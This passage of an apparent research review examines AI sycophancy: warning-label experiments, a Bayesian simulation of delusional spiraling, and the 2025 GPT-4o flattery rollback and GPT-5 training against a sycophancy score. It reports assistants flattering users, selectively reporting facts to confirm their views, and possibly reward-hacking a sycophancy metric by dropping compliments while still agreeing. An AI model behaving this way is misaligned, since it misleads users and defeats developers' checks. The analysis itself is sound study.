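The gap between the labels' effects on opinion and on influence is also smaller than it looks. The Impact label lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 and people's belief that they were in the right by 0.09, effects too close to tell apart in this study. The contrast is clearer between moral trust, which fell by 0.16 with the same label, and the intention to repair the relationship, which didn't improve.

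An earlier experiment gives a rough idea of how much influence sycophancy had before any label was added. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) used almost the same procedure as the label experiment, but had 800 people discuss a real conflict with either a sycophantic assistant or one that disapproved of what they had done. People who got the sycophantic assistant felt more in the right, by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to repair the relationship, by 0.49 points. Judging from the sample size and confidence intervals, these effects are roughly 0.6 and 0.25 standard deviations. If sycophancy was equally powerful in the label experiment, the two stronger labels removed about a seventh of its effect on how right people felt, and probably no more than a third. The Sycophancy label could have removed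 anywhere from none to two thirds of the effect on willingness to repair the relationship.

### Why people might trust an assistant less and still follow it

Cheng and colleagues had already found that a different kind of label changed people's opinion of a reply without significantly changing its influence. In another of their experiments, 801 people imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or criticised them. AI had written all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written theirs and others that an AI had. Participants who were told the reply came from an AI rated it lower, by 0.64 points for quality and 1.09 for moral trust. But the supposed source made no significant difference to how right they felt, to their willingness to repair the relationship or to how strongly a sycophantic reply affected either.

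The drop in moral trust was large, so a small loss of trust can't be the only reason that labels have so little effect. However, people can know that an adviser is an AI without knowing that it flatters. They can also doubt that a machine has integrity and still think its verdict is fair, perhaps fairer than a friend's.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may influence people through feelings that the labels left unchanged, such as being understood and cared for. They cite earlier research showing that flattery between people can affect behaviour even when people recognise that it is insincere. They also suggest that a general warning may not seem personally relevant, because people readily accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them. A user could then believe, without contradiction, that the assistant agrees with everybody and that it happens to be right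 in her case.

A simpler possibility is that the labels had less influence to remove than the comparison with Cheng and colleagues' other assistant suggests. That assistant criticised users, which a label can't do. Someone who takes the warning seriously should ignore the chatbot's agreement, since it would have agreed with anyone, but that leaves her with the opinion she had before. People who have quarrelled with a friend often think they were largely in the right. Neither experiment included a group who got no advice.

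Warnings seem to work better when an AI is trying to change people's minds. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 people, in which warnings reduced the AI's effect on political attitudes and beliefs by about 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%). In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about a misconception they held about economic policy, and it was less persuasive to those who had read that it was biased against their party. In both studies, people who distrusted the AI could keep their original opinions, whereas resisting a sycophantic assistant may require people to change theirs.

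In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues reported three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. Marvel and Ju then studied whether warnings protect people from political sycophancy, in *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (2026). "Inoculation" means teaching people about a manipulative technique beforehand so that they can resist it. Ibrahim and colleagues cite this paper as showing that warning labels don't stop sycophantic AI from making people overconfident in political discussions. The two label studies agree, so it is less likely that the labels failed only because personal quarrels are emotional.

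Another possibility is that people hardly read banners. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), people who saw an AI disclaimer at the top of the page rated its influence on them at 3.11 on average, compared with 3.12 for people who saw none. The second group was rating a disclaimer it hadn't seen, so the question may not have measured much. Some participants took AI disclaimers as a sign of honesty, and one became more confident in the information because the AI seemed aware of its limitations. A company that labels its assistant a flatterer might likewise seem more honest. Teaching people how to prompt gives them something to do about flattery, and GPT-4o copied mistakes less exactly after people took the training that Koyuturk and colleagues tested.

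### What people prefer when nobody has warned them

Without a warning, people often like sycophantic assistants better than the alternatives. In the live chats that Cheng and colleagues ran, people rated the sycophantic assistant's answers 0.46 points higher for quality than the disapproving assistant's. They also trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Participants often described sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Few people who said this are likely to have suspected that the assistant would have taken anyone's side.

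In the experiment with human and AI sources, a sycophantic reply had more influence on people who thought the adviser was objective. A label that made an assistant seem much less objective might therefore reduce its influence, but the labels above had only a slight effect on how objective it seemed. However, the influence may instead have led people to see the adviser as objective, since someone who has accepted a flattering verdict has a reason to call it objective.

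In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people each briefly discuss a personal situation with three models, labeled only A, B and C. One model agreed with the user, one stayed neutral and one questioned the user's views. Of the participants, 54.6% said they would most want to keep talking to the model that agreed with them, compared with the third expected by chance.

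People who chose the sycophantic assistant were especially likely to say that it had understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that the assistant they chose gave the most useful advice, and people who chose the challenging model more often praised its objectivity. The warning labels made the assistant seem less objective but did not make people feel less understood, so the labels may not reduce the main attraction of a sycophantic assistant.

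The attraction doesn't seem to wear off quickly. In the same paper's three-week study of 1,364 people, most participants had up to twelve conversations with one assistant. Throughout the study, those with the sycophantic version found their conversations more helpful than those with the neutral version did. Their feeling of being understood also grew faster, even though the assistant kept no memory between conversations.

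Naveed and Fain found that people rated extra-sycophantic assistants no better than an ordinary one. Their finding probably differs from these results because the studies used different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues' alternative disapproved of the user, and the neutral model in the three-assistant study had a second AI step to remove validating language. Naveed and Fain's ordinary assistant already agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one benchmark, so people who got it still got frequent agreement.

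Conlon and Schwardmann, in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, also compared an ordinary assistant with a more sycophantic one. Their 1,500 participants made decisions about, for example, investing money or sharing it with a stranger. Even the ordinary assistant raised 63% more arguments for the option a person was leaning towards than against it. People found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weak evidence that they were less willing to use it again. Together, these studies suggest that people like about as much agreement as assistants already provide. People rate an assistant lower for giving much less, but companies gain little by adding more.

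### Which cues make people suspicious

People can become suspicious of an assistant without reading a warning, and praise appears to trigger the suspicion. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with one of four versions of GPT-4o. Two versions began with a balanced overview and then adapted to the user's opinion, while the other two kept giving both sides. In each pair, one version praised the user with phrases such as "That's an excellent point!" and the other kept a neutral, professional tone.

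Participants then rated how authentic the assistant seemed, on a seven-point scale. One of the three questions was whether it was pretending something just to please its users, which comes close to asking about a folk theory. These are the average scores:

| | Adapted to the user's opinion | Kept giving both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Praised the user | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral tone | 4.09 | 3.71 |

An assistant that adapted to the user seemed less authentic than one that stayed balanced when both praised the user, but more authentic when both used a neutral tone. Sun and Wang report that this reversal was statistically significant (p = 0.033), but by a rough calculation from their standard errors, neither difference would be significant alone. Participants also barely distinguished the two tones, rating the praising versions 4.97 and the neutral ones 4.81 on the scale that checked whether the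 assistant seemed complimentary.

The interaction Sun and Wang report is for authenticity, but they summarise it as a result about trust, saying that changing its stance made a complimentary assistant less trusted and a neutral one more trusted. They connect authenticity to trust with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. People who found the assistant authentic also tended to trust it, but the experiment didn't vary authenticity separately, so other differences between people could explain the link.

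The study also found ways that sycophancy raised trust. People felt less irritated and resistant when the assistant adapted to their opinion. Praise made the assistant feel more like a social presence, which was associated with higher trust. The results therefore don't show that people trusted the assistant least overall when it both praised them and agreed with them.

Twenty-six people who talked to the version that praised and agreed were sceptical of it in their written comments, including one who compared it to a "yes man". A man who got the neutral version also noticed that it kept agreeing with him, but didn't think it was programmed to. "I think I was making good points about the future of driverless cars," he wrote. Perhaps people can attribute agreement alone to the quality of their arguments, while compliments make them look for a motive.

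Cheng and colleagues found weak evidence of the same pattern in a third experiment, with 804 people. Sycophantic replies gained less moral trust when they were warm and human-like than when they were neutral and machine-like. This result barely reached significance, and warmth is not the same as praise. Style had no detectable effect on ratings of quality or competence, or on how much the replies influenced people.

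More evidence comes from Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, who developed an eight-item questionnaire for measuring sycophancy. It has three parts. Uncritical agreement covers supporting the user's viewpoint without questioning it. Obsequiousness covers excessive flattery and eagerness to please, and excitement covers enthusiasm for the conversation. In two studies, with 291 and 295 people, participants read somebody else's conversation with a chatbot, filled in the questionnaire and judged the chatbot in other ways. The table gives the correlations from both studies, where 0 means no relationship and −1 or 1 a perfect one:

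| | Trust | Intention to use it | Quality of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | −0.01 and 0.02 | 0.01 and 0.07 | −0.08 and 0.00 |
| Obsequiousness | −0.26 and −0.34 | −0.18 and −0.23 | −0.27 and −0.33 |
| Excitement | 0.24 and 0.25 | 0.29 and 0.32 | 0.26 and 0.26 |

Readers trusted a chatbot less if they found it obsequious, but their trust was almost unrelated to how uncritically it agreed. They did notice the agreement. In the first of the two studies, they rated chatbots instructed to be sycophantic 4.46 out of 5 for uncritical agreement, compared with 2.70 for those instructed to challenge the user.

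Agreement may even have increased trust. Chatbots that seemed obsequious also tended to seem uncritical, so the distrust linked to flattery could be masking some trust linked to agreement. A rough calculation from the published correlations suggests that, among chatbots that seemed equally obsequious, more agreement went with slightly more trust, with a correlation of about 0.2 in both studies. This fits Sun and Wang's finding that quiet agreement seemed authentic.

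Part of the contrast probably comes from the wording of the questionnaire. Agreeing that a chatbot "Showed excessive flattery" is a criticism, whereas agreeing that it "Supported A's viewpoint" only describes what it did. Someone who disliked the chatbot for another reason might also be quicker to call it a flatterer. Rehani and colleagues also point out that their participants were reading other people's chats. A person in the conversation may find it harder to recognise sycophancy, because agreement with what she already believes seems reasonable.

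### How suspicion could remove praise and leave agreement

A user's suspicion changes what a reward model learns only if it affects her ratings of some answers more than others. If a warned user lowers every rating by the same amount, her choices between answers stay the same. The label experiment can't show whether warned users do this, because everyone in it talked to a sycophantic chatbot. Warned users might have marked down a candid chatbot just as much.

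The studies of praise and agreement suggest that people are more suspicious of some kinds of flattery than others. They support the hypothesis that suspicious users may rate an assistant lower for praising them but miss its quiet agreement, or take it as a sign that they are right. If so, training on their ratings would produce an assistant that gives fewer compliments but agrees with people as much as before.

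Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of users are suspicious. All users add 0.5 to the score of an answer that agrees with them. Unsuspecting users also add 0.5 for praise, but suspicious users subtract 1.5 for it. If two answers differ only in agreement, the agreeing one wins 62% of comparisons, and the reward model scores it 0.5 higher. If they differ only in praise, the praising one wins 62% of comparisons among unsuspecting users and 18% among suspicious ones, or 40% overall, so the reward model scores it about 0.4 lower. Of the four combinations of agreement and praise, an answer that agrees without praising scores highest.

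This outcome could be worse for users than open flattery. Many of the Reddit users who complained about ChatGPT recognised flattery by its stock compliments. If the compliments disappeared, these users might conclude that the company had fixed the problem, and stop testing the assistant's advice.

Some evidence suggests that a model can stop praising users but still agree with them, or the reverse. According to *Sycophancy is layered*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the 2025 paper *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* found that agreement and praise correspond to separate patterns of activity inside a model. The researchers could strengthen or weaken each one independently. The post itself reports that when instructions suppress one form of sycophancy, it can reappear in another. Neither result shows what training on users' ratings would do.

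The hypothesis also relies on measures that differ from the feedback companies collect. Ibrahim and colleagues' label study and the experiments by Cheng and colleagues used ratings of answer quality and likelihood of future use, and a standard trust scale. Sun and Wang used ratings of authenticity and several trust scales, and Rehani and colleagues asked readers about trust, information quality and whether they would use the chatbot. In the three-assistant study, people made choices, which is closer to the comparisons that train a reward model, but they chose between whole conversations. None of the studies recorded clicks on a thumbs-up or any other button in a real product, and none trained a model on people's answers.

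People's ratings might not separate praise from agreement neatly, either. Readers in Rehani and colleagues' study trusted enthusiastic chatbots more, so training could keep warm compliments and remove only the ones that sound servile. A warning might also direct people's attention to agreement, since the Sycophancy label explicitly mentions it. Someone who instead becomes suspicious after a run of compliments may keep looking for compliments.

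Researchers could test the hypothesis by showing half the raters the Sycophancy label and giving all of them pairs of answers that differ only in praise or only in agreement. If the hypothesis is right, raters who see the label should choose the praising answers less often than the other raters do, but the agreeing answers about as often.

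## A simulated user who knows the assistant may flatter

Warning people about flattery made them trust a chatbot slightly less, but there was no clear sign that the chatbot influenced them less. Perhaps they understood the warning but didn't adjust for the flattery correctly. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated user that can't make that mistake because it follows the rules of probability exactly. Knowing about flattery protected this user well, but a small risk remained.

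The researchers wanted to explain delusional spirals, in which long conversations with an assistant leave someone confident of an outlandish belief. In two well-known cases, an accountant named Eugene Torres came to think he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks thought he had made a mathematical discovery. Both eventually suspected their chatbots of sycophancy but continued to spiral.

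### One round of conversation

In the model, a user and an assistant discuss a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. The true answer is "safe", but the user starts out giving each answer a 50% chance. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random according to her beliefs. If she thinks there is a 70% chance that vaccines are dangerous, she says they are dangerous 70% of the time.
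2. The assistant draws two facts that bear on the question, such as headlines from the day's news.
3. The assistant reports one fact to her.
4. The user revises her belief, and the next round begins.

In step 3, the assistant is sycophantic with probability π, the sycophancy rate, and impartial otherwise. When it is impartial, it picks one of its two facts at random and reports it truthfully. When it is sycophantic, it reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to invent something. The assistant has no view of its own, so if she states the opposite opinion in the next round, a sycophantic report will support that instead.

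What she learns in step 4 depends on how she thinks the assistant chooses its reports. Chandra and colleagues write p_bot for how it really chooses and p′_bot for how she thinks it chooses. Her update is

new belief in H ∝ p′_bot(report | H) × old belief in H

where H is one of the two answers and ∝ means that she rescales the results to add up to 100%. The assistant's real behaviour, p_bot, determines which reports she receives but doesn't appear in her calculation. In effect, p′_bot is her folk theory of the assistant, and the model allows it to be wrong.

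### How a selected fact misleads

If vaccines are safe, each fact has a 3/5 chance of pointing to safety and a 2/5 chance of pointing to danger, since even a safe vaccine occasionally causes a severe reaction. If vaccines are dangerous, the chances are reversed.

Suppose the user says that she thinks vaccines are dangerous, and the assistant tells her about a child's allergic reaction. A naive user, who assumes that π is 0, calculates:

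P(dangerous | report) = (0.5 × 3/5) / (0.5 × 3/5 + 0.5 × 2/5) = 0.6

This would be correct if the assistant were impartial. But a sycophantic assistant that reports only true facts will mention a worrying one if either of its two facts is worrying. That happens 84% of the time if vaccines are dangerous and 64% of the time if they are safe, so her belief should rise only to 84 / (84 + 64), or about 57%. If a sycophantic assistant can also invent facts, she will hear something worrying whether vaccines are dangerous or safe, so her belief should stay at 50%.

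An error of a few points matters because it builds up. At 60%, she is more likely to say in the next round that vaccines are dangerous, which makes another worrying report more likely. Once she has heard 12 more worrying reports than reassuring ones, she is over 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous.

### From a naive user to an informed one

The model has four levels, each building on the one before. Level 0 is an impartial assistant, and level 1 is a naive user who thinks she is talking to the level-0 assistant. Level 2 is the sycophantic assistant, which picks the reports that would most strengthen a naive user's stated opinion. Level 3 is the informed user, who knows exactly how the level-2 assistant works except for the value of π. She starts by treating all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then infers both π and the truth from the reports she gets.

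The paper gives enough values to calculate how this knowledge affects the first round. Each user in the table has just said that vaccines are dangerous. An informed user's average estimate of π starts at 0.50.

| User and assistant | After a worrying report | After a reassuring report |
|---|---|---|
| Naive user | 60% sure of danger | 60% sure of safety |
| Informed user, assistant may invent facts | 53% sure of danger, π estimate 0.56 | 60% sure of safety, π estimate 0.33 |
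| Informed user, assistant reports only true facts | 58% sure of danger, π estimate 0.53 | 63% sure of safety, π estimate 0.45 |

When the assistant may invent facts, the informed user gives little weight to a report that agrees with her. She gives full weight to one that disagrees, because a sycophantic assistant would have found something to support her. When the assistant reports only true facts, agreement is better evidence, so it shifts her belief more. She also learns less about π from it, which makes flattery harder to detect.

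### What happened in the simulations

Chandra and colleagues varied π in steps of 0.1 and simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each at every value. They counted the conversations in which the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer at any point.

Naive users very rarely did so with an impartial assistant. The rate rose with π and was significantly higher even at π = 0.1. At π = 1, half of naive users became certain that vaccines were dangerous and half that they were safe, since nothing they heard depended on the truth. According to Chandra and colleagues, the outcome followed the opinion the user stated first. But a user can state a different opinion in the next round, and a calculation from the paper's values suggests that the final belief matches the first opinion only about three quarters of the time.

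The researchers also tested an assistant that invented claims at random, regardless of the user's opinion. This misled naive users too, but at every π above 0 it did so less often than sycophancy, because the false claims didn't follow what the user had just said.

Informed users reached false certainty much less often. Their risk was still significantly higher than with an impartial assistant for π from 0.1 to 0.5, and declined from 0.6 upwards. If an assistant nearly always agrees with an informed user, she soon notices and stops learning from it, so her confidence stays close to 50%. Moderate flattery is more dangerous because some of the assistant's reports are informative, and she is right to heed them.

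Restricting the assistant to true facts helped naive users, though their risk still rose with π. Informed users, however, were no longer safe at high values of π. Their risk was above the baseline from π = 0.2 and kept rising as π increased. The factual assistant also misled them more often than the one that could invent things. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective truths leave fewer signs of sycophancy, which fits the smaller changes in the π estimate in the table.

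Someone can know an assistant's strategy and still fall for it. Chandra and colleagues compare this to Bayesian persuasion, a result in economics in which a prosecutor can raise the conviction rate by choosing what evidence to gather, even if the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy.

However, if the real values of π are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as an informed user assumes, her average risk over all of them can't exceed about 1%. The odds she gives to the false answer start at 1 to 1 and, on average, neither rise nor fall from round to round. By Ville's inequality, such odds can reach 99 to 1 in at most one conversation in 99. Her risk could still be higher at some values of π. The 1% limit doesn't apply to a naive user, because her p′_bot doesn't match the assistant she is talking to.

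Chandra and colleagues argue that small risks still matter, quoting OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman: "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people". But their model can't show how many real users are at risk, because its rates apply to 100-round conversations about a single open question, with no other source of information. The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* overstates the result, which comes from simulations, not a proof.

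Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, rebuilt the model with 50-round conversations, half the original length. Naive users reached false certainty 44.5% of the time at π = 0.8 and 50.6% at π = 1, close to the original results. Informed users did so less than 0.2% of the time at every setting. This doesn't rule out the small increase that Chandra and colleagues found, because Konigsberg ran at most 1,500 conversations per setting for informed users, and the shorter conversations gave them less time to reach false certainty.

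Konigsberg then had each user talk to a friend who took her reports at face value. At π = 0.8, the friend's belief in the truth was 9.8 points lower if the user was naive, and 9.4 points lower if she was informed, than if the user had talked to an impartial assistant. Informed users mostly stay near 50% when π is high, so their friends probably failed to learn the truth rather than picked up a false belief, though Konigsberg describes the informed user as passing on a quiet bias.

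### How much depends on the assumptions

The model in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) allows any number of possible explanations, since few real beliefs are a choice between two answers. The assistant draws its examples from whichever explanation the user currently favours, and she mistakes them for independent evidence. Each user grows more confident in her own explanation, although the average belief in each explanation across many users doesn't change.

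In a test of this, 557 people tried to discover a rule about sets of three numbers, starting from 2-4-6. The rule was that all three had to be even. Someone who guesses "goes up by two" learns nothing from 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the rule. Of the people who got their examples from GPT-5.1 with its ordinary behaviour, 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who got random even numbers. Nobody had warned the participants about flattery, so this is evidence about naive users. The cause may also be the choice of examples rather than flattery as such, since people who used a version instructed to validate them enthusiastically did no worse (11.8%) than those who used the ordinary one.

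The value of π is another weak point. Chandra and colleagues put it at roughly 50% to 70% for leading models, based on a study by Fanous and colleagues. Batista and Griffiths report that this study found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases, but that models changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7%. If 14.7% is the better estimate of π, a naive user's risk would be much lower, though an informed user's risk would still be above the baseline.

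The model also keeps π the same throughout a conversation and assumes the assistant ignores what it said earlier. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), which models real conversations, found that user and chatbot influenced each other, and that the strongest influence sustaining delusional content was the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier messages. An assistant that repeats a flattering claim because it made that claim earlier could keep a spiral going even after the user expresses doubt.

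In *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, Cheng and Reshidi (2026) model a company that chooses how its assistant reports numerical estimates, and assume that users know the policy. If a user expects a repair to cost $1,000 and the assistant's best estimate is $1,400, an answer of $1,200 is sycophantic and one of $1,600 is exaggerated. The company wants the assistant to seem as reliable on this topic as on the ones it advertises. A less reliable model's honest estimates should stay closer to what users expect, so answers near their expectations make the assistant seem less reliable. If users check all answers equally often, the company therefore does best by exaggerating. If they check surprising answers sufficiently more often, it does best by moving some answers towards what they expect, because a check tends to expose a less reliable model.

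In this theory, users' checking habits shape the assistant because the company plans for them, and nothing rewards agreement directly. A folk theory could therefore, in principle, affect an assistant without changing any ratings. Users who suspect flattery might check agreeable answers as carefully as surprising ones, which would weaken the incentive to flatter. However, Cheng and Reshidi have no data on how people actually check answers.

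Chandra and colleagues describe their perfect reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist sycophancy. That is plausible for someone who relies on the assistant and tries to learn from it, but not for a user who ignores everything it reports. She will never spiral, although she won't learn anything either. Evidence on how closely real people match the ideal is mixed. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites one study in which a Bayesian model best described how people allow for an adviser's motives, and another in which listeners failed to guard against speakers who exploited their reasoning about what the speaker meant.

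Real users can also consult other people and sources. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, treat belief as a continuous quantity and find that strong enough outside evidence can reverse a false conviction. In their model, the strength of the feedback that traps a user is the assistant's tendency to echo her multiplied by her love of flattery. They set her love of flattery close to zero if she is informed, so this feedback disappears by assumption. But their equations also include a second kind of feedback, which occurs when the assistant picks true sources to suit her and she trusts them. In that case, knowing about flattery is not enough to protect her, as in the simulations by Chandra and colleagues.

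Finally, the informed user wants only the truth, unlike the Reddit users who valued ChatGPT's validation. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Playing games with knowledge*, added simulated users who want their views confirmed. They tested a system that pushes users back towards uncertainty when they grow confident too quickly. With this system, 38.7% of validation-seekers became more than 90% sure of the belief in question, compared with 0.8% of users who wanted to learn. Much of this gap is built in, because the program makes validation-seekers undo 60% of each correction. Still, the result shows why awareness may do little for someone who doesn't want to be corrected.

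### The simulated user never rates an answer

Chandra and colleagues mention training on human feedback as a cause of sycophancy, but their model doesn't include it. The user gives no ratings, and nothing she does changes π. To infer that her suspicion would affect a later assistant, we need an extra assumption about how she would rate.

Depending on that assumption, an informed user with the same theory of the assistant can reward either agreement or disagreement. In the first round, when the assistant may invent facts, a report that agrees with her moves her belief by about 3 points and one that disagrees moves it by 10. If she rewards answers for what they teach her, she will prefer the one that disagrees, and her ratings will teach a reward model to score agreement lower. If she rewards answers for supporting what she just said, her ratings will teach it to score agreement higher.

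Her messages wouldn't reveal the theory either. She never mentions flattery, and when π is high her belief stays near 50%, so she says that vaccines are safe in about half the rounds and dangerous in the rest. A company reading the log would think she couldn't make up her mind.

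## GPT-4o: rolled back for flattery, then defended by its users

Unlike the simulated user, ChatGPT's users rate answers, and in April 2025 OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o partly on their ratings. The new version flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days. In August OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a less flattering model, and users campaigned to get GPT-4o back.

### How users' ratings got into the April update

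OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. It first trains a model to imitate ideal answers written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, scoring the model's answers with several reward signals. These measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for its models, and whether users like it. The model's behaviour depends on how much weight each signal gets.

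The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change looked like an improvement when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, which probably made the shift larger.

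An invented example shows how harmless-looking changes can add up. Suppose the total score for an answer is

total = (1 − w) × P + w × U

where P is the score from the main signal, U is the predicted chance of a thumbs-up and w is the weight on users' ratings. A candid answer gets 0.7 from the main signal and has a 50% chance of a thumbs-up. A flattering answer gets 0.6 and has an 80% chance. If w is 0, the candid answer wins. If w is 0.2, it still wins, by 0.66 to 0.64. Now suppose that better memory lets the model tailor its compliments to each user, which raises the flattering answer's chance of a thumbs-up to 95%. Its total rises to 0.67, and from then on training favours flattery. Neither the ratings nor the memory would have done this alone.

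OpenAI didn't publish the real weights, and it called its diagnosis an early assessment. It also doesn't describe the obvious test, which would be to retrain the model without the thumbs signal and see whether the flattery went away. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) are more definite in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They and their New York Times colleagues interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, and they report that the company's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to the exchanges that users liked.

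It is also unclear how new this use of ratings was. In its first statement, a few days before the longer one, OpenAI said it already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach its models. It may have used them differently before, or given them less weight.

Even with these gaps, this is good evidence that ordinary users' explicit feedback helped to change a widely used assistant, though it is not evidence that folk theories did. If some users suspected flattery and pressed thumbs-down to discourage it, they were too few for the ratings to curb sycophancy.

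### Users' ratings trained the model and then helped to approve it

OpenAI's engineers had made many candidate versions of the update. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety went into A/B tests, in which small groups of users get different versions. Four employees said that users preferred the answers from one candidate, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

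The company also had people try each new model in what it called a "vibe check". A member of the Model Behavior team, which looked after ChatGPT's tone, told the reporters that the team thought HH felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

OpenAI describes a vaguer warning. It says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, though some testers were worried about the change in tone and some said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's pre-release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI chose good numbers over a few people's impressions because the users who had tried the model seemed to like it. It later called this the wrong decision.

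The A/B test results were less independent of the model's training than they looked. The tests counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups should do well on such a test even if its advice hasn't improved. Users' daily returns were a separate measure, but flattery could raise those too.

Users may have preferred HH in the A/B tests because it was also supposed to be better at science and coding, so the results don't show that they liked the flattery itself. In the experiments by Naveed and Fain and by Conlon and Schwardmann, people did not prefer an extra-sycophantic assistant to an ordinary one when the two were otherwise alike.

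The update reached all users by Friday, April 25. People immediately complained that ChatGPT was telling them they were geniuses. When one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the system prompt as a stopgap, and on Monday, April 28, it began a rollback that took about 24 hours.

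OpenAI did the rollback without further training, by replacing the model's weights with those of a version from late March that employees called GG. Sam Altman said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose the gains in maths, science and coding.

### Why ratings and protests could disagree

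Users approved of HH in tests and then protested when it was released. OpenAI has not published anything showing whether the people who complained about HH were the same people who had rated it, so the explanations here are inferences.

The users in the A/B tests and the users who complained were probably mostly different people. Only a small number of users took part in the tests. The complaints came from what Hill and Valentino-DeVries call OpenAI's "most vocal users", who are likely to know more about language models than most. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so if one in a thousand had been annoyed enough to post about it, that would have been half a million people, and the average rating could still have been high.

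The two groups also reacted over different periods. A user can press thumbs-up seconds after reading an answer, but usually has several conversations before protesting. OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Timing can't fully explain the difference, because in the three-week study by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, people who had a sycophantic assistant continued to find it more helpful than others found a neutral one.

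A third difference is between judging one answer and judging a habit. Suppose the job applicant thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant is a flatterer that would praise 95% of her drafts, while a candid assistant would praise 40%. By Bayes' rule, she should raise that chance to about 21% after one compliment, and to 89% after compliments on five different drafts. She could give the first answer a sincere thumbs-up and complain in public after the fifth without having changed her mind about what she wants, and the company would still have her early thumbs-ups.

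Social media shortens this process. A person who sees screenshots of ChatGPT praising a hundred strangers, some of whom were deliberately proposing terrible ideas, can recognise the pattern without testing it. Their objection is that the assistant would have praised everyone else too, which they can explain in a written complaint but not with a thumbs-down on a single answer.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to consider blocking a release over personality problems, even if the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to let volunteers try some models early and comment on them. It did not promise in either of its two statements to stop training on thumbs-up ratings. How much its promised focus on long-term satisfaction would help depends on how the company measures it, since HH, the update it rolled back, would have passed a test based on how often people come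 back.

### Training GPT-5 against a sycophancy score

The complaints seem to have affected training by another route. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report published with the model that August, recalls the rollback and describes the training that followed. OpenAI scored the model's responses to conversations representative of those on ChatGPT for sycophancy, then used the score as a reward signal. According to the card, this kind of training has more effect on a model than a new system prompt does.

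The people who complained in April probably helped change what OpenAI rewarded by influencing its staff's decisions, even though their posts may never have entered a training set. It is hard to say how much difference the complaints made, because work on tests for sycophancy had started before the update went out.

The card reports much less sycophancy in GPT-5 than in GPT-4o. On a fixed set of messages written to resemble real ones that could draw a bad response, the latest version of GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and the slower reasoning version 0.040. OpenAI also checked a random sample of the main model's real answers in early A/B tests and found sycophancy 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The card doesn't give the actual rates, so a 69% drop could mean a fall from 30% of answers to about 9%, or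 from 3% to about 1%.

The card also doesn't define what counts as sycophantic. OpenAI trained the model against a score similar to the one it reports. If that score mostly measures compliments, GPT-5 could have improved on it by dropping the compliments while still agreeing with people too readily, which would be a form of reward hacking. The measurement on real traffic makes it less likely that the model only learned to handle the test messages, but it wouldn't detect excessive agreement that the score misses.

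GPT-5 also let users train part of ChatGPT without pressing a feedback button. It came with a router, a program that chooses whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model answers. OpenAI says it continuously trains the router on signals including when users switch models and how often they prefer each response. Someone who always picks the reasoning model because she believes the router gives people an inferior, cheaper model is therefore supplying training data. Her belief could change which model answers other people's questions, but not how either model writes.

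### The campaign to bring GPT-4o back

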